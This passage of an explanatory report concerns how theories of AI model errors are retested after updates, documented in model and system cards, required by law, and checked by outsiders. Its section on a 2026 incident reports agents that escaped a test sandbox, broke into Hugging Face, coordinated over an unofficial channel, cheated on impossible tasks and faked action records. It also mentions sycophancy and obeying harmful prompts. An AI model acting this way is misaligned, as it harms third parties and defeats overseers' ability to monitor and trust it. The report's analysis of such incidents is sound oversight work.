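The real players could learn from their losses, so they did not stay in this position forever. But those whose update introduced new mistakes still did worse than players would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin. An update that introduced no new mistakes improved results. The artificial game penalized errors heavily and didn't let players use their own knowledge, so its results don't show how large the loss would be in a hospital.

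Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the last row of the table, C is 65/80, or 0.81. Even a fairly high score can therefore hide a serious loss if the new errors fall where people trust the model. The researchers also trained models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 patients and then on 5,000. For one kind of model, AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but C was only 0.40. Most updates involve a smaller increase in training data, so this result may exaggerate the usual problem.

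Their remedy is to give extra weight during retraining to the cases that the old model got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old model got right)

A larger λ discourages new errors more strongly. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, who may rely on the model for different cases. Readers of a public theory share the same expectations, so a developer could instead give extra weight to the cases where the theory advises people to trust the model. If new errors remain, the developer should tell readers where they are before releasing the update.

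### When to test again

A theory needs retesting when something changes that its cause depends on. The asthma theory depends on what the hospital records leave out, so a new tokenizer would be irrelevant to it, but a new column for intensive care would not. For a language model, the main triggers are:

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | lists of glitch tokens, and any claim about spelling or exact copying |
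| Pretraining data | claims about rare words, missing knowledge and shortcuts in the data |
| SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning | claims about tone, confidence, flattery and refusals |
| Any weights | claims about particular heads, directions or features, and repairs that depend on them |
| System prompt, search, other tools or filters | predictions about what users see, even if the network is the same |
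| Users or their inputs | error rates, and whether readers can still recognise the risky cases |
| Error rates, with no announced change | all predictions that users rely on, until someone finds the reason |

Removing a suspected cause is also a reason to retest, since the model's habit may survive through recycled training data, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-5.5's goblins. Users of hosted models also need to retest on a regular schedule, because they may never hear that the model has changed.

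The easiest way to retest a theory on a new version of the model is to check a new set of held-out predictions, chosen from the cases where a wrong answer would do most harm. If the predictions fail, the theory is no longer safe to use for those cases, whatever the reason. If they succeed, people can keep using the theory to anticipate errors, but anyone who plans to repair the new model should also repeat the interventions, because the same behaviour may now have a different cause. Until the results are in, users should generally keep following the theory's warnings but stop relying on its reassurances, because misplaced trust usually does more harm than unnecessary caution.

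## How should a theory be documented, and who can check it?

To retest a theory on a new version of a model, people need to know the theory's claims, which version of the model it was based on and what result would have refuted it. Developers already publish several kinds of document about their models, and some laws require them to. Most record how a developer built a model and how well it scored. They seldom explain the model's behaviour, and when they do, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test the explanation.

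### Cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that developers publish alongside a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with sections on the model's version, intended use, data, measured performance and known limits. They also asked developers to report performance separately for relevant groups of people.

Datasheets do a similar job for data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of specifications. Their *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) lists questions about why someone created a dataset, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it isn't suitable for. One question asks whether any information is missing from individual records.

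For the pneumonia records, a careful answer to that question would have mentioned the treatment patients received after admission, and a doctor reading it might have guessed the problem with asthma. But the datasheet doesn't require anyone to connect the missing information with a model's behaviour. A complete and accurate model card could also have failed to warn a hospital of the danger, and could even have made the problem harder to see. Separate results for patients with asthma would have looked good, because the model predicted that most of them would survive, and most did.

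Developers of large language models also publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and contain more explanation, though the amount varies. System cards cover the model and its safeguards, and report tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour.

### Two system cards from 2025

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) makes some claims about how training caused certain behaviors. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned details from fictional scenarios that the company had invented for an earlier experiment. Anthropic attributed this to transcripts of the experiment that had ended up in the pretraining data. Early versions were also too willing to obey harmful system prompts, which Anthropic attributed partly to accidentally leaving out a fine-tuning dataset.

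The first explanation is convincing because an invented name hardly occurs anywhere else, so finding it in both the data and the output is much stronger evidence than finding "goblin" in both. The second resembles an accidental ablation. A clean test would compare two training runs that differed only in whether they included the missing dataset.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell about 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model without extended reasoning. OpenAI lacked this kind of measurement when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from the new reward.

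Readers of either card can inspect the reported scores, test descriptions and some sample responses, and can send their own prompts to the released models. They can't search the training data, examine the weights or repeat the training. Anthropic's explanations are more specific than OpenAI's, but outsiders have no better way to check them. Both companies have released many models since, so these cards are better evidence of what such documents contain than of how current models behave.

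### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027. The Act divides the information between three audiences:

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | design, training methods, what the model is meant to optimise, data sources, computing power | the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
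| Information for companies that build on the model | capabilities, limits, how to integrate it | those companies |
| Summary of training content | main sources and types of data | the public |

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers use it to give the approximate amount of each type of data, name large public datasets, list the websites from which they collected the most content, and state whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. A summary for a model like GPT-5.5 could therefore show that the developer had trained it on earlier models' responses, but not how many of those responses mentioned goblins or that a reward had favoured the ones that did.

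Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could give officials the evidence they need to test a theory. However, the Act doesn't require a provider to explain any particular behaviour, and the public receives only the summary.

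### The American rule on predictive tools

The United States had a more detailed rule for one kind of software, but the government is withdrawing it. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-records software have had to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how the developer tested it and would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software.

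On 28 October 2026, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, published a final rule called HTI-5. The rule removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

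ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that developers told ONC most clinical users did not engage with the information. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that the work of vetting AI would shift to them. ONC may return to the subject in a later rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

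Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the information was useless. A nurse on a busy ward has little reason to read how a developer validated an alert. The person who decides whether the hospital should switch it on has more reason to, and could protect thousands of patients by reading carefully. A better test would be whether hospitals with the information chose or configured their tools differently.

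However, the attributes were not a theory. A developer could have supplied all 31 for a sepsis model without explaining that its scores rose after doctors already suspected sepsis. Hospitals can still write the old list into their contracts and could add a question about which inputs depend on doctors' decisions.

### The transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on how much they disclosed about their main models. It used 100 questions, such as whether the developer disclosed the model's size, covering the resources used to build the model, the model itself and its use after release.

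The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives an average score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did better than those that sell to consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle.

The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall in scores since 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports did considerably better.

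Users who want to anticipate errors can best use the index as a guide to where they might find evidence. It counts disclosures, so a developer could score highly without explaining any errors. OpenAI's account of the goblins would add little to such a score, though it explains more about one behaviour than most cards do.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Outsiders can test different parts of a theory depending on what they can get from the developer:

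| Access | What outsiders can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | predictions about outputs, and the effect of changing an input | causes inside the model or in its training |
| Weights | whether a component affects the behaviour, with random networks as controls | which data or reward produced that component |
| Training data | whether a suspected pattern is there, and how common it is | whether the model would behave the same without it |
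| Intermediate checkpoints | when the behaviour appeared | which part of that stage caused it |
| Everything needed to retrain | whether removing the data or reward changes the behaviour | whether a result from a small model holds for a large one |

Query access is enough for many of the warnings that users need. Anyone can write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and count the errors. Rare faults take more work. If a fault affects one response in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is

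1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 queries. Outsiders therefore need a reasonable limit on the number of queries and a version that stays the same while they test it. They also need terms of use that allow the testing.

Different kinds of access are most useful together. For example, Yang and colleagues needed checkpoints to find the stage at which sycophancy appeared, and training data to look for its source.

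A developer that won't share its weights or data can still run other people's experiments. An outside researcher sends a test, and the developer returns the results, as the manufacturer of the cost-prediction algorithm did for Obermeyer and colleagues. The researcher has to trust the developer, but can reduce how much by including some cases whose answers anyone can verify by querying the model.

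### Three accounts of a secret score

In the long dispute over COMPAS, outsiders had the model's scores but not the model. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years.

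| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows and called the score biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the third row was the right test and that a given rating meant about the same for both groups.

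Both sets of figures were correct. For any group, arithmetic fixes the share of false alarms in the first row once three other numbers are known:

false alarms = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of those rated medium or high who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders rated low. According to the records, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended. If v were 60% and m were 35% for both groups, the false alarm rate would still be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. Even full access to the model would not settle which kind of error matters more.

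A separate claim concerned how COMPAS worked. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offences, which suggested that something else related to race affected the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) disputed this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They found that the score seemed to fall steeply with age among young defendants and more slowly among older ones. After they subtracted an estimate of this curve, the rest of the score didn't need to depend on race except through criminal history.

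An invented example shows how an effect of age could be mistaken for an effect of race. Suppose that a score ignores race and gives 8 points to everyone aged 19 and 5 points to everyone aged 24. An analyst puts both ages in one band, "under 25", as ProPublica did. If two-thirds of the Black defendants in the band and one-third of the White defendants are 19, and the rest are 24, the Black defendants average 7 points and the White defendants average 6. The analyst would find a one-point effect of race even though the score ignores race.

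Rudin and colleagues' findings also cast doubt on the vendor's own account. The vendor's user guide described the COMPAS violence score as a weighted sum with one fixed weight for age, which would make the score change with age in a straight line, but they found a curve. They lacked many of the answers that defendants give to the COMPAS questionnaire, so their reconstruction was a hypothesis too. They claimed only that the score did not necessarily depend on race in other ways. The vendor could have settled this part of the dispute by publishing the formula.

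### Two reports on one intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent organisation.

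The two teams had very different access:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| People | its own staff and outside advisers | three researchers, on site for six days |
| Period examined | May to July, and earlier training | 26 June to 13 July, almost entirely from 7 July |
| Main evidence | system logs, test records and millions of past runs | about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
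| Control over publication | its own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The outside team could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test.

The reports agree on much of the explanation. Some of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents kept trying, looked for ways to cheat and found an unofficial channel for exchanging messages. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the channel. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The benchmark's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible.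 Their estimate may be higher than 22% because OpenAI's automated scorer, according to METR, checked whether an answer was right but not how an agent got it. Some "solved" tasks could therefore have been impossible too.

The reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions, while METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the scorer worked. METR's evidence is fairly persuasive, because the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers days before the attack. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. The difference matters for prevention, since hiding the solutions would not stop agents that already have them. Different agents may also have had different aims.

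A second apparent conflict concerns the records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found that at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of actions, all of them small tests. The two teams may mean different logs, and someone with access to both would have to check.

Both accounts of the agents' aims depend on the reasoning the agents wrote down, which is useful evidence but often incomplete, as the experiment with hints showed. METR also had too much text to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, including those of agents that ran on the same model. METR found that this analysis sometimes contained mistakes or adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. It disclosed these weaknesses in detail, which makes its conclusions easier to judge.

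Only OpenAI offers a theory of how training produced the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program, but it copied the program instead and received a positive reward. A review of past runs found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common during the training that contributed to the main model. OpenAI also believes agents learned to use improvised message channels because it had trained them to cooperate through an official tool.

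This theory is plausible, but a rising rate doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, because a model might also find more opportunities to cheat as it becomes more capable. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and withhold the reward for detected cheating from one of them. OpenAI reports no such comparison in its discussion of the causes. It does report preliminary experiments in which the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of their former rate. These experiments are good evidence for a remedy, but the cause in training remains uncertain.

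METR could not test the training theory because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. It had earlier called for investigators to trace misconduct to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

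### How much should developers disclose?

The strongest argument for disclosure is that errors in a theory can last for years when nobody else can test it. Analysts argued about COMPAS for four years before Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the relationship between age and its score is curved, which anyone with the formula could have seen in minutes. Disclosure also has drawbacks, which depend on what a developer discloses.

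Privacy is a good reason not to publish medical records or people's conversations with a chatbot. Even a list of influential training examples could expose a patient. But most theories don't need to include this material. A hospital can publish error rates and invented test cases, and let approved researchers work with the real records on its own computers.

Trade secrets deserve some protection when a competitor could copy them. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. METR paraphrased other passages and marked where it had done so. It also stated that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are. A company that sells a score for use in court has a weaker claim to secrecy, because defendants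 need to be able to challenge the evidence against them.

Security is the best reason for delay, because a precise account of a fault can show people how to exploit it. In early July, after agents had broken into another company's software, OpenAI reported the flaw to that company privately. Developers can treat a dangerous fault in a model the same way, warning users about the affected cases at once but withholding the exact inputs until they have a fix. Some faults have no quick fix, so the developer should also give the details to independent testers who can check whether the warning is accurate.

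Voluntary access can also affect how investigators write their reports. METR wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI's terms and asks for the kind of access and editorial independence that American investigators have after a plane crash. That seems right for serious incidents, because a company shouldn't be able to decide which causes an investigator may examine.

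For ordinary theories, a reasonable default is for the developer to publish the claim, its scope, the error rates and the test that could refute it. A developer that withholds anything else should say what it is withholding and why. If secrecy makes a causal claim impossible to test, readers should treat that claim as a hypothesis.

### A one-page record

The following format is this report's proposal, not an established standard. The example describes HomeDesk, an invented language model that sorts tenants' repair requests into "urgent" and "routine" for a city housing office. The results are also invented.

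| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | HomeDesk often marks urgent requests as routine when tenants write politely or indirectly. The proposed cause is its training labels, which recorded whether staff had replied the same day. Staff tended to answer angry messages first. |
| Version | HomeDesk 2.3, with the system prompt of 4 May 2026 and no search tool. |
| Scope | Requests in English of up to 300 words, sent through the office's website. We have not tested phone transcripts or translated messages. |
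| Evidence | Prediction: we marked 60 of 500 new urgent requests as risky before running the model. It missed 24 of those 60 (40%) and 22 of the other 440 (5%). Intervention: we wrote 300 urgent requests in a blunt and a polite version. The model marked 88% of the blunt versions urgent and 61% of the polite ones, a gap of 27 points (95% interval 21 to 33). Control: changing only the greeting made a difference of 2 points (−1 to 5). Cause: staff had answered 71% of angry urgent messages the same day and 38% of polite ones. Nobody has retrained the model. |
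| Rivals | Polite messages are longer, and the model may overlook details in long messages. With length matched, the gap was still 24 points. The habit may instead come from pretraining, which we have not ruled out. |
| Refuting result | Behaviour: a gap on 300 new pairs whose 95% interval lies entirely below 10 points. Cause: a gap at least as large after retraining on labels from repair inspectors. |
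| Date | Tested on 12 September 2026. Test again by 12 March 2027, or sooner if the model, its instructions or its users change. |
| Contact | Model records desk, city housing office. The desk publishes objections and failed replications with this record. Test messages are available on request, with names removed. |

A tenants' adviser with query access could write 300 new pairs and check the claim about behaviour without the developer's help, but only someone who can retrain HomeDesk can check the claim about its labels. In the meantime, the office can have a person read every politely worded request that the model marks as routine. That precaution is worth taking even if the labels are not the cause.
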